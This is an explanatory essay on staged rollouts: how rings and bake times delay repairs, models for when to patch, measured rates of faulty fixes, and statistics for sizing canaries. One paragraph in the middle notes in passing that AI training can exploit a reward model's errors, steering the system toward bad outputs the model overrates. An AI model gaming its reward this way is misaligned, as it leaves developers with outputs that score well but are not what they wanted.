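# Staged rollouts that delay the fix as well as the fault

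## How a staged rollout works and why repairs wait in it

In a staged rollout, the operator sends an update to a few machines or users first and then to growing shares of the rest, with a check before each increase. The update may be a new version of some software or of the data and settings it runs on. Large cloud companies release most of their changes this way, and the method has spread to antivirus updates, content filters and AI models. It limits damage because a bad update does its harm in a small group, and the operator can withdraw it before anyone else receives it. But a repair is also an update, so if it goes out through the same stages, most of the people who need it get it late.

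Testing before release catches many faults, but not enough to make staging unnecessary. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google's engineers on how the company ships software, attributes most of its incidents to new programs or new settings going live, and notes that test environments never fully match real use. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, the Amazon engineer Brooker (2022) is explicit that staging shrinks the "blast radius", the number of people a bad update hurts, but doesn't make a bad update less likely.

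### One update, ring by ring

A staged rollout updates one group of machines at a time. Engineers call these groups rings, and the first and smallest is the canary, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. After each ring gets the new version, the operator waits and watches error rates, response times and similar signs of health. This wait is called the bake time. If the signs stay good, the next ring gets the update. If they don't, the operator halts the rollout and usually rolls back, returning the affected machines to an earlier version known to work.

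In an example from Google, a new version fails 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it everywhere at once would make 20% of all requests fail, while releasing it to a canary that handles 5% of the traffic would make only 1% fail. The lower rate is better for users but hard to notice in the total, so the operator has to compare the canary with the machines still on the old version.

Real rollouts have more steps than this. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, described its own to the US standards agency NIST. Its servers were in 24 Regions at the time, and each ring (AWS calls them waves) was made up of one or more Regions. The first ring was a single quiet Region, and the second was a single busy one, where customers would probably use every part of the new code. Three Regions followed, then up to twelve, then the rest. Each ring began with its own canary, typically one machine serving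 at most a tenth of the requests. An alarm at any point triggered an automatic rollback, often before the engineer on call had started investigating.

Microsoft describes a team that releases first to the company's own staff, who put up with bugs, then to customers in one small data centre, then to public accounts, "ideally free ones", then to large internal accounts and European customers, and finally to everyone else. This order is easy to defend for a new feature, because the people who mind breakage least encounter it first.

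### The same path with a repair in it

Suppose the update is a repair that all 24 Regions need. AWS's typical minimum waits were one hour after each miniature canary, twelve hours after the first ring, and two to four hours after each later ring. The following timetable uses two hours for each later ring and treats installation as instantaneous.

| Ring | Regions in the ring | Earliest start (hours after release) | Regions still waiting at that moment |
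|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 7 | 22 | 7 |

Thirteen hours into the rollout, one of the 24 Regions has the repair. Nineteen are in the last two rings and wait at least 19 hours for it. Any scheme with growing rings delays repairs this way, because the rings grow so that most machines receive a change late.

The real wait is much longer. AWS put the total at four or five business days, because the pipeline also moves zone by zone inside each Region and adds more bake time there. It starts no deployments at night or at weekends, and many teams also exclude Fridays, so a repair that is ready on Friday evening would by default wait until Monday. The pipeline also blocks new changes while an alarm is active, because another change could make matters worse. If the blocked change is the repair, a developer has to override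 the block by hand.

Companies disagree about which stages of a rollout should have the longest waits. AWS sets the longest bake times in the early rings and shortens them as confidence grows. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* instead advises lengthening bake times with each group, to cover more time zones and patterns of use. Under that schedule, a repair reaches the largest groups only after the longest waits.

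The order of the rings matters as well as the timing. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, finished rebuilding its release process in 2026. On the system that runs customers' own code, updates now reach free customers first and move most slowly to the most critical groups. This protects the critical groups from bad updates, but it also means they get repairs last, which is the wrong order if they have the most to lose from an unrepaired fault.

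Extra staging slowed changes at Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites and filtering attacks on them. Before two outages in October 2025, a customer's change of settings reached the whole network in 5 to 10 minutes. Afterwards the engineers added stages and lengthened the bake times, which raised the figure to about 45 minutes (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025). These changes include firewall rules, so a customer trying to block an attack had to wait just as long. By March 2026 the time had fallen to about 20 minutes, after the engineers added a process on each server that tries out new settings before the live system loads them, and it was expected to fall to 15 by the end of April (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, *Azure Front Door*, 2026).

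The delay is deliberate. Microsoft writes that the tools for Azure, its cloud platform, "intentionally sacrifice velocity" to give problems time to appear. Most operators also have a way to speed up emergency changes. At AWS, an urgent repair goes through the usual steps with shorter waits between them, overseen by very senior engineers. Microsoft lets a fix for the most severe class of bug go straight to the affected machines, while fixes for minor bugs pass through every ring.

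### Where the time goes

Rollout is only the last part of the delay that people experience. The whole delay, called correction lag, runs from when a fault or new threat takes effect until its repair reaches those affected. In that time, someone has to detect the problem, diagnose it, and build, test and roll out a repair.

Cloudflare's (2025) timeline of its outage on 5 December 2025 shows roughly how long it took to detect the fault, prepare a fix and roll it out. At 08:47 UTC engineers changed a setting through a system that reached every server within seconds. The change set off an old bug, and customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began to get errors. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and by 09:12 everything worked again. Detection therefore took about three minutes and rollout about one.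 Engineers spent the 21 minutes in between finding the cause and preparing the reversal, which required no new code.

Staging would have exposed fewer people to error pages during those 21 minutes, without shortening that time. If the setting had gone first to 5% of servers, with traffic spread evenly and detection just as quick, errors would have hit about 1.4% of traffic instead of 28%. Staging limits the damage a bad update does while people are still noticing it and working out what to do.

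The part that staging lengthens is rollout, and whether that matters depends on the other four. If a flaw takes a month to find and a fortnight to fix, another day in the rings is a small addition. If the fix takes an hour, the rings are nearly all of the lag. Published dates don't always allow the separation. In CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which the security company issued after a faulty update of its own crashed Windows machines, engineers added a missing safety check to the program on 25 July and promised general release by 9 August. Those two weeks included adapting the fix to several older versions, so staging can't take the blame for all of them. (CrowdStrike had by then blocked the fault by other means, which made the wait easier to accept.)

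A bake only catches faults that appear before it ends, so staging can also delay a change while giving little protection. The bad settings behind the second Azure Front Door outage, on 29 October, went through a staged rollout and passed every health check, because the crash came from a clean-up task that ran later. By then the settings were everywhere.

### Own faults and outside threats

The wait for a correction starts either with a fault that the operator introduced in its own update or with a problem from outside, such as new malware or a newly discovered vulnerability in existing software.

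A fault of the first kind can be fixed by going back to the previous version. This rollback can be quick because that version has already been tested in real use. Some AWS teams replace as few as 5% of their machines at a time when they install something new, but 33% at a time when they roll back. The delay protects the machines still waiting for the update, because they are running the version that works.

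Brooker points out that a rollback can't restore data that a bad version has corrupted or lost, or retrieve data it has leaked. Sometimes the saved copy is also bad. The faulty settings at Azure Front Door had passed their checks, so the system stored them as the "last known good" version that an automatic rollback would have used. Recovery took about four and a half hours because another defect made the servers discard their stored settings and rebuild them from scratch. Operators may also stage the rollback itself. Microsoft's *Azure status history* records that during an incident on 30 September 2026, at 23:55 UTC, engineers linked the trouble to an earlier performance change and chose to roll it back. They began the rollback at 01:15 in one region, where they checked the results first.

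Returning to the previous version doesn't help against an outside threat, because that version has the same hole. The operator needs a forward fix, a repair that is itself a new version. The machines waiting in the later rings are now the ones in danger, and every hour of bake time is an hour in which an attacker can reach them. Brooker notes that an attacker may learn of a flaw at the same time as the operator. Choosing how fast to release the fix is hard because it is also new code or data and may be broken, so all the reasons for staging an ordinary update apply to it. Azure Front Door's operators choose caution even for attack signatures, the patterns the network uses to recognise malicious traffic. They update these daily, in several stages, with a bake of more than 12 hours.

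The Cloudflare outage involved both kinds of trouble. That week researchers had disclosed a critical security hole in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. To protect customers, Cloudflare was gradually raising the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off through the instant system, which broke traffic. Reversing that change ended the outage in a minute, but no reversal could have closed the hole in React.

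The delay depends more on whether a good earlier version exists than on whose mistake it was. A flaw that has been in the operator's own code for ten years is the operator's fault, but there is no recent version without it to restore, so the repair has to go out through the rings. Google's engineers similarly observe that an operator with no means of rolling back must find the defect, patch it and release a new version while the outage continues, which will almost certainly prolong the harm.

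Signature lists, spam filters and reward models repeatedly need forward fixes because each is an imperfect stand-in for what its operator wants. An antivirus maker wants to stop harmful programs, but a signature list can only match patterns seen in known ones. A spam filter is meant to catch messages the recipient doesn't want, but it can only score their features. A reward model, which developers train to score an AI system's outputs and then use to steer that system's training, takes the place of human judgment about which outputs are good. Each stand-in gets some cases wrong, and sooner or later those errors are exploited. Malware authors rewrite their code and spammers reword their messages. A reward model's errors can be exploited without an adversary, because training pushes the AI system towards whatever scores well, including bad outputs that the model overrates. The operator then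 repairs the stand-in against that particular exploit, much as CrowdStrike revises its detection rules from new data on attacks. The repair has to be new because the previous version would be no better against the exploit. If repairs are released in stages, the delay recurs with each new exploit.

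## Weighing a bad update against a late one

How long a repair should wait depends on how likely it is to be broken and how fast harm builds up without it. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) expressed this choice as a formula in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, which considers a system administrator who has just received a security patch from a vendor. Installing it at once could cripple a working system, while waiting could give an attacker time to break in.

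### One administrator and one patch

The model compares two expected costs on each day t after the patch comes out. Patching on that day costs the labour of installing the patch, plus the expense of recovering from a bad patch multiplied by p_fail(t), the probability that the patch is bad and nobody has noticed yet. Not patching costs the expense of recovering from a break-in multiplied by p_breach(t), the probability that the open hole leads to one. Vendors were making patches easier to install, so Beattie and colleagues drop the labour. The administrator should then patch on the first day when

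p_fail(t) × cost of a bad patch ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of a breach

The risk of installing a patch falls with time. Any faults are present from release but come to light only as people use the patch, so one that has been in use for two weeks without reported problems is safer than one released this morning. The risk of leaving the vulnerability unpatched rises, at least at first, as news of it spreads and attackers write tools to exploit it.

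Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, the administrator should patch once the chance of a break-in reaches a tenth of the chance that the patch is bad. Beattie and colleagues suggest that the costs are often similar, because recovering from either can mean reinstalling the system. A break-in usually adds work, such as finding out what the attacker did, but a patch that silently corrupted files for a year could cost more than a break-in.

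The paper describes the day when the two costs are equal as the cheapest day to patch. Its formula compares the right costs, but that day isn't always the cheapest. The total is lowest when one cost is falling as fast as the other is rising. Suppose the expected cost of a bad patch starts at $100 and halves every ten days, while the expected loss from break-ins grows by $7 a day. The two are equal after about eight days, when they total $114, but patching on the first day would have cost $100.

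### The data behind "10 or 30 days"

To estimate p_fail(t), Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public list of known security flaws. Twenty-four had no patch to judge. Of the other 112 patches, vendors left 92 alone and revised or withdrew 20, about 18%. The median time from a faulty patch's release to the announcement of its defect was 17.5 days. The mean was 64 days because a few defects took very long to surface, including one that took 500 days. In 16 of the 20 cases, the vendor released a new patch when it announced the problem. Three of the replacements were also faulty.

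They had no comparable figures for p_breach(t). Many victims never report a break-in, and the risk differs greatly between a public web server and a machine behind a company firewall. They therefore told administrators to estimate it for their own sites, and offered those who couldn't a shortcut based on the patch data alone. The curve of problems vendors had resolved by each day bends at about 10 days and again at about 30, so a pragmatic administrator might patch at one of those points.

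Twenty faulty patches are very few for locating two bends in a curve, and Beattie and colleagues say that more data would have strengthened the inference. Waiting also removed less of the risk than the advice might suggest. After 17.5 days, vendors had announced half of the defects. That left 102 patches with no announced defect, 10 of which were bad, so the wait had cut an administrator's risk of installing a bad patch from 18% to about 10%.

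The count of bad patches is also rough. A revision doesn't prove that the original broke anyone's system. One Microsoft patch counted as bad for six months, although it caused trouble only in the last two, after the release of a larger Windows update that conflicted with it. The count may also have missed some revisions, because the database sometimes pointed only to a vendor's original notice.

Leaving out the risk of a break-in is a bigger problem. The Honeynet Project, which put deliberately vulnerable machines online to watch attackers, found that a system with months-old holes could survive for only a few days, so ten days would be a long time to leave one open. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) used attacks by well-resourced groups between 2008 and 2020 to estimate how delay affects the odds of compromise. Compared with updating immediately, the odds were about five times as high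 for organisations that updated later but within the month, nine times as high for those that updated every three months, and twenty times as high for those that updated every seven months. These ratios apply to organisations that such groups target, so they are a poor guide to the danger to an ordinary home computer. How soon attackers exploit a new hole also varies a lot.

### Organisations with many patches to install

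An administrator usually has to deal with a stream of patches. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, models patches as arriving at random and differing in severity. In this model, the organisation chooses how often to patch on a regular cycle and when to pay extra to install a patch between cycles.

In the model by Ioannidis and colleagues, an organization has targets for confidentiality (keeping intruders away from its data), availability (keeping its systems running) and its security budget. The model squares any departure from each target and multiplies it by a weight. The best policy has the lowest expected total. Because managers react to each patch as it arrives, the equations have no neat general solution, so the researchers simulated a year of patch arrivals many times.

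The table compares a military organisation, which puts more weight on confidentiality, with a financial one, which weighs confidentiality and availability equally. The results are for the case where patching between cycles costs three times as much as patching on schedule.

| Organisation and equipment | Patches installed between cycles, per year | Longest wait for a patch (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Military, users' computers | 5 | 6 |
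| Military, network | 6 | 0.5 |
| Financial, users' computers | 2.2 | 10 |
| Financial, network | 0.75 | 3.5 |

Network patches were rare in the simulation, about six a year, but each indicated a serious hole, and the military organisation installed all of them between cycles. For patches to users' computers, the financial organisation's longest wait was four days longer than the military organisation's. This was mostly because the financial organisation minded interruptions more relative to break-ins, so no single number of days could suit both.

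The figures are only illustrative, because Ioannidis and colleagues chose the weights and costs after talking to practitioners rather than measuring them. The model also leaves out the danger that Beattie and colleagues started from, which is that a patch may be faulty. In its equations, a patch can be expensive or inconvenient, but installing it always returns the system to its targets. The model can therefore justify waiting for the next scheduled cycle, but not waiting to see whether the patch breaks other people's machines.

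### How often security patches are faulty

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) is a later and much larger study. Li and Paxson collected more than 4,000 fixes for more than 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects, then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same flaw or the earlier fix. For 440 flaws, the fixes were spread over more than a day. They examined 50 of these by hand. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, and four cases had both problems.

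Extrapolating from the sample suggests that about 7% of security fixes in the whole collection were incomplete and about 5% broke something. Li and Paxson think both figures are too low, because their search could find only follow-ups that explicitly mentioned the original fix. The median time to a follow-up was 33 days when the original fix broke something and 181.5 days when it was incomplete.

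Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, found lower rates in a larger collection. Out of 25,113 flaws with open-source fixes, 641 (2.6%) had an incomplete first fix and 119 (0.5%) had one that introduced a bug. But they counted only the fixes listed in the US National Vulnerability Database, which often misses later ones. When Li and Paxson searched the projects' own histories as well, the share of flaws with several fixes rose from 11.5% to 22%. The 0.5% is therefore best read as a minimum.

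Ordinary bug fixes seem to go wrong at least as often. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) cites research on four large operating systems in which at least 14.8% to 24.4% of fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect. Fixes may have improved somewhat. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel have gradually become less common, though some still appeared in 2021.

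For someone deciding when to install a patch, the rate of fixes that break something matters most. An incomplete fix may give false confidence, but it usually leaves the machine no worse off than waiting would. The 18% from 2002 includes both kinds of bad fix, which is one reason it looks so high beside 5% or 0.5%. All the later figures describe changes to source code, and a vendor's testing may catch some of the bad ones before they reach customers. A vendor planning a rollout would do better to use its own record of withdrawn updates.

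### If everyone waits

An administrator who waits for others to find a patch's faults depends on those others installing it first. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, and add that they don't expect everyone to listen. Readers discussed the problem in the comments on LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002), a summary of the paper on a Linux news site. One predicted a spiral in which bugs would surface later because most administrators waited, and the next study would then recommend waiting even longer. Another thought that any sensible administrator would try the patch on a test server straight away. A third replied that the vendor had already tested it, so the remaining bugs were the ones that appear only in real use. That reader still expected enough people to install patches immediately, because users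 differ so much.

The same argument came up again in 2026, this time about dependency cooldowns. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, and many projects fetch new versions automatically, so an attacker who takes over a trusted package can publish a malicious version that reaches all those projects at once. A cooldown tells a project to ignore any version younger than, say, a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes how William Woodruff, who promoted the idea, examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Most were noticed in less than a week, and Woodruff estimated that a short wait would cut exposure by 80% to 90%. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that several widely used tools, including npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv, added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026 to protect against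 such attacks.

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns depend on less careful people getting hacked first. He would rather have the central package servers hold back every new version for a few days while scanners and willing volunteers examine it. Debian, a version of Linux, makes packages wait between 2 and 10 days before they enter its testing release. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, lets users choose a source that holds new versions back for 48 hours (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*).

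Woodruff answers that the first to look are mostly security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. This is convincing for malware, because a scanner can find malicious code in a package that nobody has installed. Even if every project waited a week, the scanners could use that week to look. The argument is much less convincing for the ordinary bugs that the LWN readers discussed. If a fault appears only under real use, waiting ten days won't reveal it unless someone installs the update during that time.

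Cooldowns also delay security fixes. Some of Brockmeier's readers wanted a way for urgent releases to skip the wait, but others pointed out that an attacker in control of a package could use the same exemption. Paterson suggests having a person review urgent releases quickly while keeping the automatic checks.

A vendor that stages its own updates decides which machines go first, so it doesn't need volunteers. But those machines must install the update and do real work with it. If the customers in the first ring have set their own delay of a week, the vendor learns nothing from a six-hour bake about how the update behaves on their machines.

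### The same choice for a vendor

A vendor has to weigh a bad update against a late one for all of its customers together. The calculation below extends the administrator's model to that case. It is an illustration with made-up figures, not a published result, and it uses five quantities:

- q is the probability that the update is faulty.
- H is the harm a faulty update does to each machine that receives it.
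- s is the share of machines that receive a faulty update before the vendor notices and stops.
- h is the harm each machine suffers per hour without the fix.
- D is the mean rollout delay, the average time a machine waits for a finished update because of staging.

If the vendor releases to everyone at once, the expected harm from a faulty update is qH per machine. With staging, only the share s receives it, so the expected harm falls to qsH, a saving of q(1−s)H. The price is delay. With probability 1−q the update is good, and then the average machine goes without it for D hours that it didn't need to wait. That costs (1−q)hD. Staging pays when

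q(1−s)H > (1−q)hD

If the update is faulty, customers have to wait for another one whether the vendor released it in stages or all at once. The calculation treats this extra wait as equal in both cases and leaves it out.

In an example rollout with four rings, 1% of machines get the update at once, 10% have it by 6 hours, 50% by 24 hours and all of them by 72 hours. Each ring's contribution to D is its share of the machines multiplied by the time they wait.

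| Hours after release | Machines added | Machines updated so far | Contribution to D (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 6 | 9% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 24 | 40% | 50% | 9.6 |
| 72 | 50% | 100% | 36 |

D is therefore about 46 hours, and the last ring accounts for 36 of them. Releasing to that ring at hour 36 instead would cut D to 28 hours without changing the schedule for the first half of the machines.

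Suppose that 0.5% of updates are faulty, that a faulty one does $400 of harm to each machine, and that the vendor notices the fault when only the first 1% of machines have the update. Staging then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.99 × $400, or $1.98, per machine. When D is 46 hours, the expected cost of waiting exceeds that saving once h passes about 4.3 cents an hour. If D were 2 hours, the break-even rate would be about $1 an hour.

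To see what 4.3 cents means, suppose a break-in costs $400 per machine, the same as a faulty update. Staging is then worthwhile as long as attackers break into fewer than about one machine in 200 during the average wait, which matches the assumed rate of faulty updates. When the costs are equal, the vendor is comparing the chance of a breach with the chance of a bad update, much as the administrator does.

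The answer depends heavily on q and H. If 5% of updates were faulty, as in Li and Paxson's estimate for fixes that break something, the break-even rate for the 46-hour schedule would rise to about 45 cents. But most of those errors probably wouldn't cost $400 on every machine, so a vendor using the 5% rate should also use a lower H. If better testing cut faults to 0.05%, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.4 cents, which would weaken the case for delaying an urgent fix.

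s matters less until it gets large. In this schedule, s is 1% only if the vendor notices the fault within six hours. If noticing takes between 6 and 24 hours, 10% of machines have the bad update, and the break-even rate falls only to 3.9 cents. Between 24 and 72 hours, half of them have it and the rate is 2.2 cents. After 72 hours, staging has delayed the fix without protecting anyone. The time needed to notice a fault also limits how far a vendor can shorten D. Compressing these four rings into about three hours would give a D of 2 hours, but the vendor would have only about 16 minutes to notice a fault in the first ring, and some faults take much longer to show.

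The formula also treats h as constant and equal for everyone, but h can jump when attackers start exploiting a vulnerability, and it is far higher for an exposed server than for a machine that rarely goes online. A schedule that looks acceptable on average can therefore leave a small group of customers much worse off than if they had received the fix on the first day. For a new feature that nobody urgently needs, h is close to zero, and staging is worthwhile whenever it catches a harmful fault before everyone has it.

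### Faults in the operator's own updates

In the cases so far, the harm from waiting has come from outside, for example from an attacker. The harm can also come from a fault in the operator's own update. Staging then lets the operator catch some faults in the early rings, but the faults it misses last longer if it stages repairs as well.

Let L be the time from a fault taking effect until the operator has found it and built a repair, and let c be the share of faults that staging catches early. If the operator releases everything at once, each fault lasts for L. If it stages everything, including repairs, the share c does no harm and the rest last for L + D on average. The expected duration is then (1−c)(L+D), which is shorter than L only when

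c > D/(L+D)

An operator that takes 30 days to find and repair a fault, and whose rings add an average of 6 days, needs to catch more than 6/36 of its faults, or 17%. That should be achievable with moderately good monitoring. An operator that needs only 2 hours, but sends the repair through the 46-hour schedule above, has to catch more than 46/48, or 96%. If it catches 90%, the other 10% last 48 hours each, so the average is 4.8 hours per fault, compared with 2 hours without staging. As an operator gets faster at finding and fixing faults, it therefore has to speed up its rollouts too, or staging its repairs will do more harm than good.

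The result assumes that harm is proportional to both the number of affected machines and the time they stay affected. This doesn't hold for a fault that erases data as soon as it arrives, because a quicker repair won't bring the data back, and limiting how many machines receive the fault helps however long L is. The formula counts faults caught early as harmless, but they do harm the canary machines, so the true threshold is slightly higher. It also uses the same L with and without staging.

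The formula's most important assumption is that a missed fault takes effect everywhere at about the same time, after the rings have finished, roughly as the delayed crash did in the second Azure Front Door outage. Many other faults start on each machine as soon as it installs the update. If the repair goes through the same rings at the same pace, the machines that get the repair late also got the fault late, so the two delays cancel out. The threshold therefore applies mainly to faults that stay dormant during the rollout, but these are also the ones that early rings are least likely to catch.

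In this formula D is the delay of the repair, which can differ from the delay of the original update. An operator can release new versions slowly and still roll back everywhere at once. D is then close to zero, so the threshold is too, and staging is worthwhile even if it catches only a few faults. In Cloudflare's outage of December 2025, L was about 24 minutes and the reversal took about one more minute to reach every server, which gives a threshold of 1/25, or 4%. If the reversal had gone through the 46-hour schedule, the threshold would have been 99%. A forward fix can't skip the rings as safely as a rollback can, because it may be faulty itself.

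## How long each stage has to last

Operators hold an update in a small ring to gather evidence about it. They need more evidence when a fault is rare, hard to tell from ordinary trouble, or slow to appear.

### Counting failures

The simplest case to plan for is a fault that crashes some share p of machines soon after they install the update, in a way that can't be mistaken for another problem. If the operator installs the update on n machines chosen at random, the chance that none crashes is (1−p)ⁿ. When p is small, n has to be about 3/p for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

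| Share of machines that crash | Machines needed for a 95% chance of seeing a crash |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

By the same arithmetic, even if 1,000 canary machines run without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 crashed machines in a fleet of 10 million.

A single crash shows that an update is faulty only if the operator knows that the update caused it, and large systems have failures all the time. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of that name that monitors rollouts at Microsoft Azure. In one of its examples, faults appeared on more than 200 clusters of machines around the time of an operating system update, but defective firmware caused them. Azure had more than 300 rollouts every day, and about 45% of clusters received several in a day, so even when a rollout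 did cause a fault, there could be many possible culprits.

The operator therefore has to compare failure rates. Suppose 2.0% of users complain about the current version of a service, and a new version raises this to 2.2%. The operator gives the new version to one group and keeps an equally large group on the old one. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

16 × r(1−r) / d²

where r is the average of the two complaint rates and d is the difference between them. Here that is 16 × 0.021 × 0.979 / 0.002², or about 82,000 users per group. The 16 comes from two conventional standards. The first is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The second is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, so one such fault in five would still get through.

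Because the formula squares d, small rises take many more users to detect than large ones. Detecting a rise to 3.0% would take about 3,900 users per group, while detecting a rise to 2.1% would take more than 300,000.

Without a comparison group, the operator can only check whether complaints rose after the release, and complaints also vary with weekdays and holidays. *Safe Velocity*, a 2019 paper from Microsoft by Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, reports that ordinary staged rollouts typically detect only changes of about 10% or more reliably, while randomised comparisons can often detect changes of less than 1%. The rise from 2.0% to 2.2% is a 10% change, so an operator without a comparison group might or might not notice it.

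### Bigger canaries and slow faults

A larger canary collects the evidence sooner. If a service has a million users a day, and different people come each day, a 1% canary needs just over eight days to reach 82,000 users, while a 5% canary needs less than two. The same number of people use the worse version in both cases, so the larger canary does little extra harm if the fault is subtle. But if the fault is obvious and alerts take three minutes, as they did at Cloudflare in December 2025, the 5% canary exposes five times as many users to errors before the alert.

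Updating more machines won't reveal a fault sooner if the fault needs time to develop. If a fault appears only after three days of use, it won't appear in the first hour, even on a million machines.

Many slow faults are less regular than that. A program with a memory leak keeps taking memory without releasing it, until the device runs out and the program crashes. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) describes how some devices may crash within minutes and others after hours, depending on their memory and how people use them. In a real canary test that split devices evenly between an old and a new version, the paper's method detected a rise in such crashes almost immediately. A large canary helps because it probably includes some of the devices that fail first. The method estimates how many devices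 would have crashed by now if all of them had the new version, and does not predict later crashes.

At Azure, most catastrophic problems appeared within an hour of a rollout, but one fault was discovered more than 32 hours afterward. It affected only a few machines at a time, without a spike in failures. Faults like this often need a particular trigger, such as a customer opening a certain directory. Gandalf therefore runs a quick analysis of the hour before and after each installation, and a slower one that covers 30 days.

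Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in rollouts of the software that hosts customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Its developers also report no misses, but they counted a miss only if a bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so a fault that never became a major incident wouldn't have counted. Thirty days isn't always enough either. The defects Beattie and colleagues studied took a median of 17.5 days to surface, but some took far longer.

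### Checking results as they arrive

An operator wants to stop a bad update as soon as the evidence is good enough, which means checking often. Ordinary statistical tests allow for only one check. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% for a single check, checking five times as the data build up raises it to about 14%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix making this mistake, known as peeking, and then searching for faults that didn't exist. If the update is a fix, a false alarm also keeps it from the people who need it.

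A sequential test solves the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each check, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the operator looks. Netflix's test calculates a band of uncertainty around the measured difference between the old and new versions. The band is wide at first and narrows as data come in. If the band excludes zero, the versions differ and the test stops. The test also stops if the whole band fits inside a tolerance the developer chose beforehand, and the developer can then treat the versions as equivalent.

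The method compares the full spread of results, because averages can hide harm. A release might leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making some of the longest waits much worse.

In one Netflix canary, the new version made films slower to start, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's earlier tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. Both faults took effect at once, and Netflix has an enormous flow of data, so a smaller company with a subtler fault is unlikely to detect it as quickly.

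Clearing a good update takes much longer than rejecting a very bad one. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance of error and wants to know that the share of films starting within any given time differs by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. The Netflix formulas then require up to about 52,000 observations per group, compared with about 14,000 for a test that allows only one check. Most repairs work, so most of them need the extra observations.

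The tradeoff is similar in the complaint example. By a formula in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), a sequential test would need about 130,000 users per group, compared with 82,000 for a single check at the end. But if the new version doubled complaints from 2% to 4%, the sequential test would usually stop after a few thousand.

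### Choosing the size of the next ring

Zhao and colleagues' basic schedule at Uber gave a new feature to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, moving up once a day. They compared fixed schedules like this with two methods that adjust to the results so far. The power-based method makes each ring just large enough to detect the smallest fault the developer cares about, up to a cap. The risk-based method makes the ring as large as possible while limiting the chance of losing more than a set amount, such as 1,000 users' trips.

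The methods were tested on a week of data from a real feature that had caused no harm. Half of the tests included an artificial fault that worsened the main measure by about 5%. Each figure in the table comes from 200 repetitions.

| Method | Hours to detect the fault | Hours for the harmless feature to reach everyone | Faulty runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 12% |
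| Fixed (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based method was fastest at both tasks, although Zhao and colleagues warn that other settings could change the ranking. Even so, the harmless feature took more than two days to reach everyone, partly because a rollout could advance only once a day.

LinkedIn's *SQR* framework (2018) includes an algorithm that recommends the next step in a rollout. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) adds a limit on the total harm a rollout may do. The developer sets this limit and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, for example 5%. The method divides that chance among the stages, so if ten stages share it equally, each gets about 0.5%. Before each stage, the method uses the results so far to estimate the update's effect and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then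 picks the largest group, up to half of the users, that keeps the risk within the stage's share.

Across several kinds of rollout, each simulated 5,000 times, the harm exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the 5% allowed. The method failed when the update became more harmful from one stage to the next, because it sized each group by assuming the group would react like earlier ones. A fault that builds up slowly during the rollout could cause the same failure.

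This method could work very well for repairs with visible benefits, because it measures harm as the difference between the new version and the old one. If a repair reduces complaints, the estimated harm becomes negative and the next group can be much larger. The method can't speed up a security patch this way before attacks begin, because patched and unpatched machines look the same.

### When the canary isn't like everyone else

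The calculations so far treat the canary as a random sample. In practice, the first rings are often staff, volunteers or non-paying customers. Xia and colleagues found that users typically opt into early rings, which attract enthusiasts, bloggers, system administrators and developers. These people give more detailed feedback than most users, but a problem can easily go unnoticed if it affects a group with few members in the ring.

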